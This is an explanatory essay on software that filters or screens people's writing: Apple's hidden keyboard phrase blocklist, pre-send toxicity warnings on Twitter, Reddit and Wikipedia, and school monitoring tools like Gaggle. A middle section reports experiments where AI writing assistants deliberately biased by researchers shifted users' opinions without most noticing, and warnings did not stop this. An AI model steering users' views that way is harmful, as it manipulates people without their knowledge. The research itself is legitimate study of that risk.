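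Apple stores each phrase in the phone's list as a 32-bit fingerprint, a number calculated from the text. The same phrase always gives the same number, but nobody can work backwards from the number to a single phrase. Kauffman therefore had to generate millions of plausible phrases, calculate their fingerprints and check which ones appeared in Apple's table. Fingerprints save space, since 4,513 of them take up only about 18 kilobytes. They also make the list unreadable to anyone who opens the file, whether or not Apple chose them for that reason.

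The match is exact, so phrases with slightly different wording aren't blocked. The list contains "Taiwan is country" but not "Taiwan is a country". Entries do cover other forms of their words, but not reliably. "Sleepy Joe" also blocks "sleepier Joe", but when Reuters swiped "Tibetan independence", it often got "Tibetan independences".

Fingerprints can also match by accident. There are 2³², or about 4.29 billion, possible fingerprints, and two different phrases may share one. If the calculation spreads phrases evenly, the chance that an innocent phrase has the same fingerprint as one of the listed phrases is:

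list size / 2³² = 4,513 / 4,294,967,296 ≈ 0.00000105

That is about one in 950,000. A candidate word in the middle of a sentence can complete five sequences, one of each length from two to six words, which raises the chance to roughly one in 190,000 per candidate. The true chances are slightly higher because the table also holds entries that Kauffman could not decode.

*Phrases excluded from iPhone keyboard suggestions and swipe typing* reports 176 meaningless strings that match the English list by coincidence. The iPhone blocks them just as it blocks real entries, but hardly anyone will ever want to type them. At a rate of one chance match per 950,000 strings, finding 176 would take around 167 million candidates, so the figure mostly reflects how many strings Kauffman tried.

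A phrase that accidentally shares a fingerprint with a listed one will fail every time, on every iPhone with the same list, whereas a classifier that wrongly flags one sentence may pass a slightly different one. A sensible phrase that matched by accident would also look exactly like a deliberate entry. About ten in ten million ordinary phrases should match by accident, so chance could explain an isolated oddity, but not clusters such as "Tamil" followed by "homeland", "guerrilla", "militant", "rebel" or "separatist".

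### Political and one-sided entries

Kauffman told Reuters that the entries are overwhelmingly vulgar or offensive, or about drugs, sex or violence. The argument has been about the other entries. The English list includes "Tibetan independence", "Kashmir dispute", "NSA surveillance" and "school shooting". The Hebrew list has only six entries, including "the occupied territories". The Turkish list contains "Armenian genocide", the Italian one "Crimea is Russian" and the French one "immigration too high".

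Local newspapers focused on entries about their own politics. The Irish Times' *Many are predicting a ‘United Ireland’ but Apple Inc is not* (2026) led with Irish unity, while Meduza's *Apple blocked swipe-typing for 100,000 words and phrases* (2026) highlighted Russian phrases about Putin and deploying troops. The Russian list is hard to assess as a whole because, according to VPNLab.io's *iPhone keyboard quietly refuses to suggest about 100,000 phrases, researcher finds* (2026), Kauffman has decoded only part of it.

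In Chinese, by contrast, the keyboard still offers a listed word when someone types it in pinyin, but once she picks it, the keyboard stops suggesting what comes next. Listed words include the usual shorthand for the 1989 Tiananmen crackdown and the name of Liu Xiaobo, the jailed Nobel laureate. The list for Traditional Chinese, the script used in Taiwan, includes the names of both the Kuomintang and China's Communist Party, while the list for Simplified Chinese, the script of mainland China, includes only the Kuomintang.

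Several English pairs are also lopsided. Swipeblocked shows that the list contains "white man" but not "black man", "bad girl" but not "bad boy", and "read gay smut" but not "read smut". The last pair is the hardest to defend, since the only difference is the word "gay". Yet "white woman" and "black woman" are both on the list, and so are left-wing and right-wing conspiracies. It seems more likely that people or software assembled the list piece by piece than that it follows a consistent political line. Kauffman warns that a phrase's presence "says nothing about why Apple added it".

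Apple's edits show that someone maintains the list, but not why each phrase is on it. Apple added "Dictator Trump" in iOS 16.1 and "sleepy Joe" in iOS 16.2, according to VPNLab.io. "President Trump" and "President Bush" were on the list from 2022 until Apple removed them in iOS 26.3. An American company has no obvious reason to suppress the ordinary title of two presidents, so the most likely explanation is a cautious rule about political names that was too broad. The only addition in iOS 27.0 was "Zionist propaganda". Another entry, "iMessage isn't working", seems to protect only Apple.

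### The dispute over censorship

Besides its general statement about avoiding inappropriate or offensive suggestions, Apple told Reuters only that users can always type specific words and override any suggestion. It did not comment on the list's size or contents, including the political entries.

Kauffman called the list "a very light-touch form of censorship" that could still have a large effect at Apple's scale. Macworld's editor disagreed that it was censorship, because users can always type a word one character at a time. The editor guessed that Apple was more worried about lawsuits and bad publicity than about policing speech, but still found the approach "overreaching". Reuters said the list was not a ban, but thought Apple's choices could quietly shape how people communicate.

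The two sides agree about what the keyboard does but differ over whether making a phrase slightly harder to write counts as censorship when people can still write it. Macworld's editor has the better case on the ordinary meaning of the word, because a person who wants to write "Tibetan independence" loses a few seconds. The loss is greater for people who depend on swiping or suggestions, perhaps because they have difficulty tapping small keys, and it happens in every app they use.

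Companies also have a good reason to withhold some phrases. If Apple's keyboard offered "Trump" after "dictator", many people would take it as Apple's opinion. Kauffman accepts that Apple would want to keep people from accidentally sending obscene messages or inflammatory slogans. David Greene, senior counsel at the EFF, could also see an argument for curbing unwanted suggestions, although part of him found the list "creepy".

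Greene objected mainly to the secrecy. He told Reuters that users should be well aware of the list and able to customise it to some extent. This objection stands even if the list is not censorship and every entry on it is reasonable. If an Irish republican thinks her keyboard keeps writing "Iceland" because of a glitch, she cannot object to the rule that causes it. Macworld's editor proposed a setting that would be on by default and easy to turn off, but Apple's support page listed no such setting as of 15 November.

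Nobody has yet shown that the list changes what people write. Reuters and Kauffman tested how the keyboard handles a phrase, but not whether users then choose a different one. Better evidence on steering comes from experiments in which people see suggestions.

### Completions that carry an opinion

Williams-Ceci and colleagues published two such experiments, with 2,582 participants, in *Science Advances* in March 2026. People wrote about contested social issues while an AI assistant offered to continue their sentences. The researchers had set up the assistant to favour one side. In a survey afterwards, those who had written with the assistant reported attitudes that had moved towards its position. Most did not notice that the suggestions were biased or that they had been influenced.

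Part of this could be ordinary persuasion, in which people read a good argument in a suggestion and change their minds. To test this, Williams-Ceci and colleagues showed other participants similar suggestions as static text rather than as completions while they wrote. The interactive assistant shifted attitudes more, so reading the arguments cannot explain the whole effect. Something about encountering them mid-sentence must add to it.

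The researchers also warned some participants before they wrote, and others afterwards, that the assistant was biased. Neither warning reduced the shift. This makes it harder for a company to justify opinionated suggestions with a notice. It also matters for consent, since a person can be told about an influence and still be unable to resist it.

In an earlier experiment, reported in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked about 1,500 people to write a post on whether social media is good for society. Some wrote with an assistant that the researchers had configured to argue for one answer. Both their posts and the opinions they later reported leaned towards the assistant's side. For someone sending a message, the effect on the text may matter more, because the recipient reads only what is sent, whether or not the sender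 has come to believe it.

*Reactive Writers* (2026) proposes an explanation of how suggestions steer writers, based on interviews with people who had written with an AI assistant and an analysis of writing sessions. A writer usually has to work out an idea before she can put it into words, but an assistant's suggestion often arrives before she has finished thinking, so she judges that idea instead of producing her own. If it seems acceptable, she takes it and develops it in her own words, which means the assistant has supplied the direction even where she has written most of the sentences.

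This would explain why people feel in control. The writers in the study knew they could reject or edit anything, and they did make real decisions, but about options the software had offered them. It would also help explain why the warnings failed. Warning a writer to distrust the assistant's arguments does not restore the idea she would have had if the suggestion had come ten seconds later. Interviews and session records cannot prove that this process caused the shifts in attitude. A direct test would vary the delay before each suggestion and check whether the attitudes of people who had more time to think shifted less.

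Suppose Maria types "I can't believe you" and pauses. She may go on to write about trust if the assistant suggests "told them without asking me", or about old grievances if it suggests "would do this to me again". Both suggestions are polite, and no toxicity classifier would flag either, but the choice between them could determine what she and the recipient argue about for the rest of the evening.

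### Rewrites that replace the writer's words

Unlike a completion, which adds to a draft, a rewrite replaces it. The writer has already formed her own thought before the software intervenes, so the mechanism in *Reactive Writers* should apply less strongly. But the software can now change the whole message, including its tone, its emphasis and what it leaves out.

Röttger and colleagues (2026) studied how this kind of help affects people's writing, using general-purpose assistants that nobody had set up to push an opinion. The study covered 29 dimensions, with 2,939 writers and 11,091 readers. Including readers makes it especially relevant to messages, because writers are poor judges of how their text will come across to others.

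People preferred the AI text 63% of the time, which counts against the idea that companies are forcing rewrites on unwilling users. An assistant that offers a rewrite beside the original lets people choose the version they prefer. One that replaces the draft automatically would get it wrong in the other 37% of cases, even if everyone's preferences were well informed.

The edit rate was 23%. People who leave a rewrite alone may be satisfied with it or may be in a hurry, and we can't tell which from this figure. Either way, it weakens the common defence that writers stay in charge of these tools because they can change anything they dislike, since being able to edit protects a writer's voice only if she does it. Disclaimers had no effect in this study, much like the warnings in the experiments on completions.

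Röttger and colleagues also tested two ways of making the assistant itself behave better. One was prompting, which changes the instructions the language model receives with the draft. The other was reranking, in which the software produces several versions and selects among them by a chosen standard instead of defaulting to the first or smoothest. Both approaches reduced user acceptance.

Product teams commonly judge a writing feature by how often people accept its output, and the mitigations lower that rate. A company could add one in good faith and remove it a few months later because acceptance had fallen. A personal setting that keeps suggestions closer to the user's own words might also be less popular in use than in surveys.

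Maria's outburst shows why acceptance is an incomplete measure. An assistant might turn "You lying bastard. Never speak to me again" into "I'm really hurt by what you did, and I need some space", and she may accept it gratefully. The new version is kinder and may be closer to what she feels, but it drops the accusation that her brother lied and turns a permanent break into a temporary one. If she meant the accusation or the permanent break, her brother will respond to the assistant's message as though she had written it.

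### From experimental assistants to ordinary keyboards

The experiments on opinion used assistants that researchers had deliberately biased and that offered whole arguments on political questions. An ordinary keyboard offers a few words at a time, from a much smaller model. The programmer Jack Cook reverse-engineered one version of Apple's model, which Willison's *A look at Apple’s new Transformer-powered predictive text model* describes as having 34 million parameters and a vocabulary of 15,000 tokens (words or pieces of words). A model of that size can finish a stock phrase but is unlikely to argue for the death penalty. The shifts that Williams-Ceci and colleagues found therefore shouldn't be assumed to apply to everyone with a phone.

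Ordinary predictions can affect wording without anyone intending it. In *Predictive Text Encourages Predictable Writing* (2020), Arnold, Chauncey and Gajos asked people to caption pictures with and without word suggestions. Although nobody had biased the suggestions, the captions written with them were shorter and contained fewer words that the system had not predicted. People tended to write what was easiest to enter, and sometimes left out a detail they would otherwise have mentioned.

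Suggested replies in chats can also change the mood of a conversation. *Artificial intelligence in communication impacts language and social relationships* (Hohenstein, Kizilcec and colleagues, 2023) found that people who used them wrote faster and in more positive language, and that their conversation partners felt closer to them and saw them as more cooperative. But partners who suspected someone of using suggested replies thought worse of that person. If Maria's brother believes her phone wrote her apology, it may fail even if it is a good one.

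These two studies make it plausible that Apple's phrase list has some effect, since people use words more when a keyboard suggests them. The effect on any one phrase is probably small, because someone writing about the Kashmir dispute already has the subject in mind and will type it out, whereas someone captioning a picture has no particular reason to prefer one adjective to another. Apple removed "President Trump" from the list in iOS 26.3, so researchers could test for an effect by comparing how often the phrase appeared in public posts from iPhones before and after the update, with Android posts as a control.

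Everyday products are also becoming more like the software in the studies of completions and rewrites. Assistants such as Write with Siri can compose and revise text, rather than just offer three predicted words. Researchers would have to measure whether each product's suggestions lean towards particular opinions, and repeat the test whenever the company changes the model.

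## Warnings, delays and blocks before a message is sent

Warnings, delays and blocks interrupt the writer openly, after she has chosen her words but before anyone else has read them, whereas suggestions and rewrites can change a message without her noticing. In *Key to Kindness*, the most direct test of such interruptions on a phone keyboard, Warner and colleagues compared eight versions of a warning with no warning.

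### How the keyboard experiment worked

In December 2022, Warner and colleagues asked 575 adults in the UK to reply to six conversations designed to make people angry, three in a simulated WhatsApp and three in a simulated Twitter. For Twitter, they took BBC News posts that had attracted hostile replies and showed each with a provocative comment underneath. For WhatsApp, they wrote quarrels between relatives and partners, tested them on three groups of volunteers, and kept those most likely to draw an aggressive reply.

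The keyboard passed each draft to Perspective, a toxicity classifier from Google, and stepped in when the score went above 0.60. The researchers set the threshold fairly low on purpose because they also wanted to see how people reacted to doubtful flags. The warnings differed in three ways:

- the keyboard checked the draft after every word, or only when the person pressed send;
- the person could carry on immediately, or had to wait 30 seconds;
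- the notice was generic, or it included the toxicity score as a percentage.

Combining these options gave eight versions, and a ninth group saw no warnings. The researchers tried delays of 10 to 60 seconds on pilot users and chose 30 seconds because they wanted a pause that people would notice but could tolerate. None of the versions blocked a message permanently, so anyone willing to wait could still send their original words.

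### What the warnings changed

Even when provoked, fewer than three in ten participants (165 people) wrote anything that the keyboard flagged. They wrote 203 flagged messages, and in 125 cases (about 62%) the version they sent scored below the threshold. Scores fell by an average of 0.27 between the flag and the final message. In the control group they fell by only 0.04, which could easily be chance.

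The control group had only about 22 messages above the threshold. The standard error of its average was 0.06, so the true change without a warning could plausibly be anything from a slight rise to a fall of 0.16. The plausible range for the overall fall starts at 0.23, so the warnings very probably lowered the scores, but the size of their effect is less certain.

Showing the percentage made no difference. The 30-second wait lowered the final score by a further 0.15 when the warning appeared on sending, but it had no detectable effect when the warning appeared during typing. Three of the four combinations of timing and delay worked about equally well, while a warning on sending that people could dismiss at once worked less well.

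This may be because someone who has pressed send has already decided to send the message, so she is harder to stop than someone who is still choosing her words. One woman who had used the weak version said of her finished message, "it's like you've already committed to it".

For a product designer, the result seems to favour a small banner during typing, which worked as well as locking the keyboard and annoyed people less. But the software has to analyse the draft after every word to show that banner, so the least obstructive version also monitors the writer most closely. The comparison is also limited evidence, because it rests on roughly 25 messages per version and was one of several interactions the researchers tested.

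### Problems with the measurements

Perspective's scores were used both to trigger the warnings and to measure their success. If Maria changed "bastard" to "b*stard", or replaced the insult with a subtler cruel remark that the classifier misses, her score could fall while her brother felt just as hurt. Human raters could have checked whether the messages had become kinder by comparing the drafts with the final versions without knowing which was which.

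Warnings during typing raise another problem, because the "before" score is for an unfinished message, which the classifier may have misclassified. Some of the apparent success of these warnings could therefore come from people finishing their sentences as planned. The control group corrects for this only if the software scored both groups' messages at the same points in typing.

The count of revisions has the same weakness. Warner and colleagues counted a message as revised if its score changed, and reported that people revised more often when the warning appeared as they tried to send the message. That comparison means little if finishing a sentence can count as revising it. Their finding on delays is easier to interpret, with the odds of a revision about four times as high with the 30-second wait as without it.

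The quarrels were also staged, and participants knew they were taking part in a study. They may have been ruder than usual because no real relationship was at risk, or more willing to follow the keyboard's advice. Fewer than one in five flagged messages came from the Twitter threads, too few to analyse separately, so the experiment mostly concerns private chat. It also took place in a single session, so it can't show how people respond after many warnings.

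### Phantom messages and private chats

Warner and colleagues then interviewed 17 of the people whose messages the keyboard had flagged and reviewed their drafts with them. All 17 saw some value in a moment to reflect, including those who had sent their message unchanged. One man felt a little guilty when the notice appeared and instinctively reread his message.

One woman interviewed preferred to be warned when she sent a message rather than while she typed, because she could get her frustration out first and then change the text. For someone who writes phantom messages, a warning during typing interrupts the venting. Warner and colleagues compare such drafts to thoughts, which an AI system would now evaluate.

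People were more protective of private chats than of public posts. One man said he would happily send his bank card details to his mother, but not if something was recording them. Interruptions also bothered people more on WhatsApp, where messages go back and forth quickly, than on Twitter. One woman thought that repeated pop-ups during a family argument might make her angrier. A keyboard can intervene in private chats, where a platform often can't, but that is also where people least want it to.

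Several participants disliked being supervised. One called the system "controlling and almost sort of nannying". Another admitted that he had probably worded later messages to keep the notice from reappearing, although he saw no reason to "water myself down". Because toxicity scores don't show whether a writer reconsidered or gave in, a drop in his scores would have counted as a success in the experiment, even though he regarded the change as a loss.

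Others were more relaxed. One woman would rather put up with some unnecessary pop-ups than go without the feature. A man who welcomed advice said restrictions might put him off. He was more open to blocking illegal messages, but there were doubts about whether software could identify them.

### Twitter's prompt

*Reconsidering Tweets* (Katsaros, Yang and Fratamico, 2021) describes a six-week trial on Twitter with 219,052 users who had each written at least one reply that the company's classifier rated as offensive. Twitter randomly assigned half of them to see a warning when they tried to post such a reply. The warning showed their text and let them edit it, delete it or post it anyway.

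Before the trial, the researchers asked people to judge a sample of the replies that would trigger the prompt. In 95% of cases, most raters considered the reply toxic. Twitter users therefore had more reason to take the prompt seriously than users of a keyboard that flags mostly harmless messages.

Users posted 69% of the prompted tweets as written, cancelled 9% and revised 22%. The researchers compared the old and new versions of 100 edited tweets to find out what the revisions achieved. The table applies the study's percentages to 1,000 prompts.

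| What the user did | Out of 1,000 prompts |
|---|---|
| Posted the tweet unchanged | 690 |
| Cancelled it | 90 |
| Edited it to something less offensive | 81 |
| Edited it, but left it equally offensive | 132 |
| Edited it to something more offensive | 7 |

About 17% of prompts (90 + 81 = 171 in 1,000) therefore led someone to withdraw or soften a tweet. The sample of edits was small, so the true figure could be roughly 15% to 19%. Many of the other edits were cosmetic. In 18% of the edited tweets, people only disguised a swearword, for instance with asterisks, and in 23% they changed nothing of substance. Such edits make it riskier to rely on a classifier alone, as the keyboard experiment did.

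Over the six weeks, people in the prompted group sent 6.4% fewer offensive replies than the control group. This is much lower than 17%, the share of prompts that led people to remove or soften an offensive reply, largely because Twitter prompted people about only some of their offensive replies. Users in the control group sent an average of 6.2 offensive replies each, but users in the prompted group saw only about two prompts each, partly because Twitter showed nobody more than two a day. At a rate of 17%, two prompts would account for a drop of about 0.3 offensive replies per person, but the actual drop was 0.4. Some of the remaining drop probably came from people writing fewer offensive replies in the first place, since 12.9% fewer people in the prompted group went on to write a fifth tweet that qualified for a prompt.

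The total number of replies did not fall, so the prompt does not seem to have discouraged people from talking. About 2.9% of other users' replies to prompted tweets were offensive, slightly less than the 3.1% in the control group.

Katsaros and colleagues expected the prompt to save people from posts they would regret, and so to reduce the number of tweets they later deleted. Deletions did not change. The prompt may still have helped writers, since people can regret a tweet without deleting it. But the trial gives better support for using the prompt to protect other people than for the paternalistic aim of protecting writers from themselves.

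The effect also weakened with use. People cancelled 11% of tweets at their first prompt, and became more likely to post unchanged with each further prompt. The effect would fade sooner with a keyboard that checks every app, because people would see prompts more often. All three researchers worked for Twitter at the time, and the company funded the study, though they did report that they found no effect on deletions and that the response to prompts faded.

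### Warnings that offer help

A warning may work better if it helps the writer find other words. *SpeakSoftly* (Chan, Lan and colleagues, 2026) tested this with couples who often argued by text. Its chat app held back a message if a language model classed it as verbal aggression, and a skip button let the writer send it unchanged. One version showed only "Verbal aggression detected". Two others explained how to rephrase the message, one in a neutral tone and one in a warm tone, with thumbs-up symbols and points as rewards.

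The main analysis covered 31 people. Each discussed real but moderate disagreements with their partner in four sessions, one with each version and one without any intervention. Afterwards they rated their own communication on a seven-point scale. The median rating was 5.00 without an intervention, 5.29 with the warning alone and 5.71 with either kind of guidance. Only the guided versions were rated significantly higher than no intervention.

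This seems to conflict with the keyboard experiment, where a notice alone lowered toxicity scores. Both results can be right, because a notice may get someone to delete a swearword without making the argument feel any better. A sample of 31 may also be too small to detect a modest effect, and volunteers who know which version they are using may rate helpful-looking advice generously.

Fourteen participants then used the app in real arguments over four weeks. Some found the warm version too long to read when they were upset and preferred the brief, neutral one. Others pointed out that hardly anyone would move a heated argument to a separate app, so Chan and colleagues suggest building the feature into existing messaging services. A system-wide keyboard would also remove the need to switch apps, but unlike couples who open a special app to argue better, most phone users have not asked for help.

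The app also defines aggression much more broadly than abuse. Its definition includes accusations and commands, so it could hold back Maria's message "You told them about my debts" even though her brother did tell them. Someone who wants to practise a gentler style might accept this, but the app would discourage everyone else from making a true and serious complaint.

Software can instead draw the writer's attention to the other person's feelings. Su, Zierau and colleagues (2025), in *Emotionally Aware Moderation*, asked people to answer an anti-abortion comment by a user called Eva. Before posting, some saw an analysis of the emotions in Eva's comment, some saw an analysis of their own draft, and a control group saw neither. Compared with the control group, hate speech scores fell significantly only among those who saw the analysis of Eva's comment.

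Several people who saw the software's scores for their emotions thought the scores were wrong, and some felt censored. One participant had mentioned rape as a case where abortion is necessary. Removing the word "rape" lowered the "fear" score, although the participant had not been afraid, so the scoring effectively rewarded the participant for cutting the central fact of the argument.

The benefit of seeing Eva's emotions needs confirmation. The main study included only 103 people after the researchers excluded 58 who failed its checks, and they made many comparisons. The improvement came from women, while men's hate speech scores rose slightly. If a larger trial confirmed the benefit, designers would have a gentler alternative to judging the writer, but the software would also have to analyse what the writer's correspondent wrote.

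A platform may not need to check individual drafts. In *Can Platform Design Encourage Curiosity?*, a 2026 experiment, encouraging social media users to be curious reduced toxicity without reducing engagement. The encouragement was general and didn't respond to particular messages. This approach can't catch Maria's insult, but it avoids monitoring her drafts and giving her false alarms.

### How much delay is useful

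Delays are meant for people who are upset, but they may be the people least willing to tolerate them. *Queueing for Civility* (2025) concerns a system that holds posts in a queue before they appear. About 42% of participants who felt calm, and about 42% of those who felt happy, thought the delay was helpful. Everyone who felt frustrated thought it was detrimental.

A delay can work even when people dislike it. Warner and colleagues cite an experiment on Discord, a chat platform, that limited people to one message every two minutes. Participants found the limit frustrating but wrote more thoughtful messages. *The Impact of Response Latency and Task Type on Human-LLM Interaction* (2026) summarizes research on AI assistants in which people skimmed past slight friction and found heavy friction a burden, which suggests aiming for a moderate amount. Nobody has shown that 30 seconds is the right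 delay for an angry text.

How much a delay burdens the user also depends on how often the software is wrong. With the 363 false alarms and 82 correct warnings a year from the earlier example, a 30-second delay would hold up Maria's harmless messages for about three hours in total. If she withdrew or softened 17% of the harmful ones, as people did on Twitter, the phone would interrupt her 445 times to change 14 messages. A short notice might be worth those interruptions to her, but a compulsory wait would be much harder to defend.

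### Wikipedia's tone prompt

Wikipedia has tested a similar feature, Tone Check, which prompts less experienced editors to reconsider promotional or otherwise biased language before they publish. The Wikimedia Foundation's *[A/B Test] Report on Tone Check leading indicators* (2025) gives results from the first two weeks of a trial on the French, Japanese and Portuguese Wikipedias.

Editors completed 66.7% of the edits in which the prompt appeared, compared with 68.3% of similar edits in the control group. They dismissed at least one prompt in 57% of the published edits that had triggered it. Other editors still undid prompted edits less often, at a rate 5.3% lower on desktop computers and 19% lower on mobile devices. Only 125 published edits had triggered the prompt, and the foundation warned that it needed more data.

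In its plan, *[MILESTONE] Run an A/B test to evaluate impact of Tone Check* (2025), the Wikimedia Foundation decided before it had any results that it would pause the expansion if completed edits fell by 20% or more, or if the prompt led to more destructive edits. When the foundation prompted people to add references in late 2025, the edits improved, but people completed slightly fewer of them. A keyboard company could also commit in advance to withdrawing a warning if people dismissed it too often.

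Wikipedia editors have agreed on rules for neutral language, and other volunteers can judge whether an edit follows them, whereas Maria and her brother have no such rules for their quarrel. The trial therefore supports using prompts where people share a standard, but it is weaker evidence for using them in chats where bias and strong feeling are normal.

### Warnings about scams

Scam warnings might persuade more people than warnings about rudeness do, because they can tell writers something they don't know, as in the case of the stranger posing as Maria's bank. None of the experiments described so far tested scam warnings, so the 17% figure from Twitter doesn't show how well they would work.

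Warner and colleagues cite a large study of phishing in organisations, in which detailed warnings worked no better than simple ones. But phishing warnings usually concern messages that people receive, while a keyboard's warning would appear later, when the victim already trusts the scammer enough to answer.

A delay also has a clearer purpose here than in a quarrel. Scammers often rush their victims, and half a minute gives Maria time to look up her bank's real number. But the scammer could tell her to expect a warning and ignore it, or get the password from her by phone. A trial would therefore have to measure whether people lost money or gave away their passwords by any route, not just whether they deleted the draft.

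False alarms would be a problem for scam warnings too. A man who willingly sends his mother his card details would trigger any rule that looks only for card numbers. To avoid that, the software would need to identify the recipient, which a keyboard often can't do.

### What happens when software blocks a post

The closest evidence on blocking comes from Reddit, a site made up of separate discussion communities. *Post Guidance for Online Communities* (Horta Ribeiro, West and colleagues, 2024) studies a feature that lets volunteer moderators write rules for drafts. If a draft breaks a rule, the software can show a message, refuse to submit the post, or both. One community, for example, blocks a post until its title ends with a question mark.

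The trial ran for 63 days in 33 communities. The researchers randomly assigned 97,616 people to draft their posts with or without these rules. People with the feature submitted 13% fewer posts. Yet 5.8% more of their posts were still up after 72 hours, and Reddit's automatic moderation removed 34.9% fewer. Some people evidently fixed posts that moderators would otherwise have taken down, while others gave up on posting. The feature had no significant effect on how active people were in the community afterwards.

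Some people may have lost legitimate posts even though more posts survived overall. Someone who abandoned a good post because she couldn't satisfy a clumsy rule would be indistinguishable from the rest of the 13%. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues also measured the feature as a whole, so their main results don't separate the effect of refusing a post from the effect of explaining the rule.

Many of the rules were also much easier to apply than a ban on abuse. Software can check for a question mark without error, and the writer can see how to comply. If the software refused Maria's message for being "toxic", she would have to guess which words to change, and she might have done nothing wrong. The communities had also chosen to use the feature, and anyone who disliked one community's rules could post in another, whereas a block in Maria's keyboard would apply in every app.

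*Filtering Offensive Content Changes Its Visibility but Not User Behavior* (2026) reports two trials of a different measure, hiding messages after they were posted on the neighbourhood network Nextdoor. This did not change how people behaved. None of the trials described here stopped adults from sending private messages. To judge such a block, researchers would have to follow what people did next, because Maria could rephrase the insult or say it to her brother by phone.

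## Screening that reports to others, and people who cannot refuse it

When software reports Maria's draft to someone else, that person decides what happens next, and she may find out only when they react. A mistaken report can also lead to a suspension or an arrest, whereas a mistaken warning wastes a few seconds.

In August 2023, classmates in a chat teased a 13-year-old Tennessee girl about her tan and called her Mexican. When one asked what she was doing on Thursday, she joked about killing Mexicans. Monitoring software on her school account picked up the message, and police arrested her the same morning. *Schools are using AI to spy on students*, an Associated Press investigation (Lurye, 2025), reports her family's account that officers strip-searched her and kept her in a cell overnight. A court later ordered eight weeks of house arrest.

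The software had not misread her words, and people had several chances to ask what she meant. But Tennessee had passed a law that year requiring schools to report any threat of mass violence to the police immediately. The head of Gaggle, which made the software, told Lurye that the school hadn't used it as intended and that he wished it had been "a teachable moment". A company has little control, though, over what the recipient does with a report.

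### How schools monitor what pupils write

American schools run the largest known systems that report people's writing to someone in authority. Almost half of the country's schoolchildren use school devices with software that scans for signs of self-harm or suicide, according to a New York Times investigation summarised by Reason (2024). One vendor, Gaggle, covers about 6 million pupils in roughly 1,500 school districts. Its competitors include GoGuardian, Securly and Lightspeed.

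*'Why does my boyfriend hit me?'* (Bryan and Lurye, 2025), a joint investigation by The Seattle Times and the Associated Press, describes how Gaggle works. Gaggle scans what pupils write or search for on a school laptop at any hour, and on their own devices whenever they log into a school account. If the algorithm finds a possible sign of bullying, self-harm or violence, it sends a screenshot to Gaggle's staff. They alert the school if they think the matter may be serious, and telephone if they think someone is in immediate danger. In rare cases, when nobody at the school answers, Gaggle may ask the police to check on the pupil.

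This is close to system-wide screening, except that it follows the school account as well as the device. It also has mixed aims, since alerts about self-harm are meant to protect the pupil who wrote the text and alerts about threats are meant to protect other people. Another reason for screening, Gaggle's head told Bryan and Lurye, is that a school may be liable if it misses a threat made on its own computers.

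### Alerts and false alarms

The companies seldom publish error rates, so most available figures come from school districts. The figures in the table come from the two Associated Press investigations.

| District | Period | Alerts | What is known about them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lawrence, Kansas | 10 months | More than 1,200 | Officials judged almost two-thirds to be nonissues |
| Vancouver, Washington | October 2023 to October 2024 | Nearly 2,200 pupils affected | About 10% of all pupils, and 1 in 4 at an arts school |
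| Owasso, Oklahoma | 2023–24 school year | Close to 1,000 | 281 concerned suicide and 168 harassment |
| Polk County, Florida | Four years | Nearly 500 | 72 led to involuntary hospitalisation |

The districts counted different things, so the table can't show which had the most accurate software. Polk County has more than 100,000 pupils, and its low total may include only the alerts that reached its school safety programme. That would also help explain why about one in seven of the alerts it counted ended with a pupil in hospital.

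The most useful figure comes from Lawrence, where roughly a third of alerts were worth attention, compared with 18% in the earlier hypothetical base-rate example. But people had already reviewed Gaggle's alerts and removed the more obvious mistakes before officials dismissed two-thirds of the rest. More than 200 of the dismissed alerts were about homework. One pupil told Lurye that the software had flagged her for editing a friend's college essay that contained the words "mental health".

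Simpler software can be much worse. The district's older keyword filter produced 546,572 detections for review in the period after Gaggle launched there, according to the Lawrence Journal-World, and an official said a large majority were false. None of these figures shows how many pupils in danger the software missed.

An alert can do harm even when the software classifies the text correctly. The Vancouver district accidentally gave reporters access to almost 3,500 unredacted pupil documents. In them, at least six pupils had written about being gay or transgender, or about struggling with their gender, and the alerts may have revealed this to school officials. In Durham, North Carolina, a self-harm alert led to a pupil being outed to an unsupportive family, according to an advocate who spoke to the school board. A better classifier might not have prevented this, because the alert may well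 have been right about the self-harm.

A survey by the Center for Democracy and Technology, an American digital rights group, suggests that these harms fall unevenly. The Pitch's *Some Missouri schools use AI, digital tools to prevent suicides* reports that 55% of LGBTQ+ pupils said flagged activity had got them or someone they knew into trouble, compared with 41% of other pupils. Many pupils can know about the same incident, so these percentages overstate how many got into trouble themselves. The gap is still a reason for districts to check which pupils their alerts affect.

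### Punishment for a deleted draft

A pupil at Marana High School in Arizona was at home before school when his mother suggested he talk to his English teacher about a bad grade. He began an email on his school laptop, typing and deleting a series of jokes. In the last one, he threatened to shoot up the school unless he got a better grade. He read it to his mother in a silly voice, deleted it and closed the laptop.

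Within an hour, the principal called to say that Gaggle had flagged a threat and sent a screenshot. The student's mother explained that she had been there and that it was a joke. The school suspended him for ten days anyway, and the principal pushed for another 45, according to Arizona Agenda. His mother told KGUN 9, a local television station, that he would never have typed the joke if he had known how closely the school was watching his keystrokes.

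In Marana, a boy was punished after screening caught a joke he had typed but not sent. Participants in Warner and colleagues' keyboard study worried about checks on such "phantom messages". Dunn (2026) points out in *Public Schools’ Eye of Sauron* that the boy showed the restraint a school should want when he thought better of the joke. A warning before sending is supposed to produce that result, but the school had no way to reward it because the screenshot showed the joke before he reconsidered.

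Schools have a reason to look at drafts. A pupil who is planning an attack or thinking of suicide may write about it without sending it to anyone, and a school that checked only sent messages would miss that. But a deleted sentence is weak evidence of what someone intends, so it can justify a conversation more easily than a suspension.

The family sued, and Dunn reported in September 2026 that the case was before a trial court. The US Supreme Court has limited schools' power to punish what pupils say off campus. The district argues that anything written on a school laptop or account counts as on-campus speech, even if the pupil writes it at home. The EFF, which filed a brief in support of the family, replies that pupils would then never be out of the school's reach. It also objects that poorer pupils would have less freedom of speech, since they are more likely to depend on a school laptop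 for private use.

### The administrators' case

School staff who defend monitoring usually do so because of particular pupils. Tracy Clements, a counsellor in Neosho, Missouri, told The Pitch that she dismissed the software until an alert sent her to the home of a pupil who seemed close to taking an overdose. She thinks it finds children who hide their distress well, because "kids are more honest with Google". NextDraft's *Talking Out of School* quotes a New York Times report of a girl who texted a friend that she planned to overdose. The alert went to the school's head counsellor, who contacted the police. The girl had taken about 15 pills by the time an officer reached her, but she got to hospital.

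It would be hard to tell either family that the school should not have looked. According to K-12 Dive, researchers at RAND, an American research institute, also heard of pupils at imminent risk whom no other school programme would have found. In one district near Seattle, a middle school pupil who may have been a victim of trafficking used Gaggle to ask for help, knowing that a member of staff would read the text.

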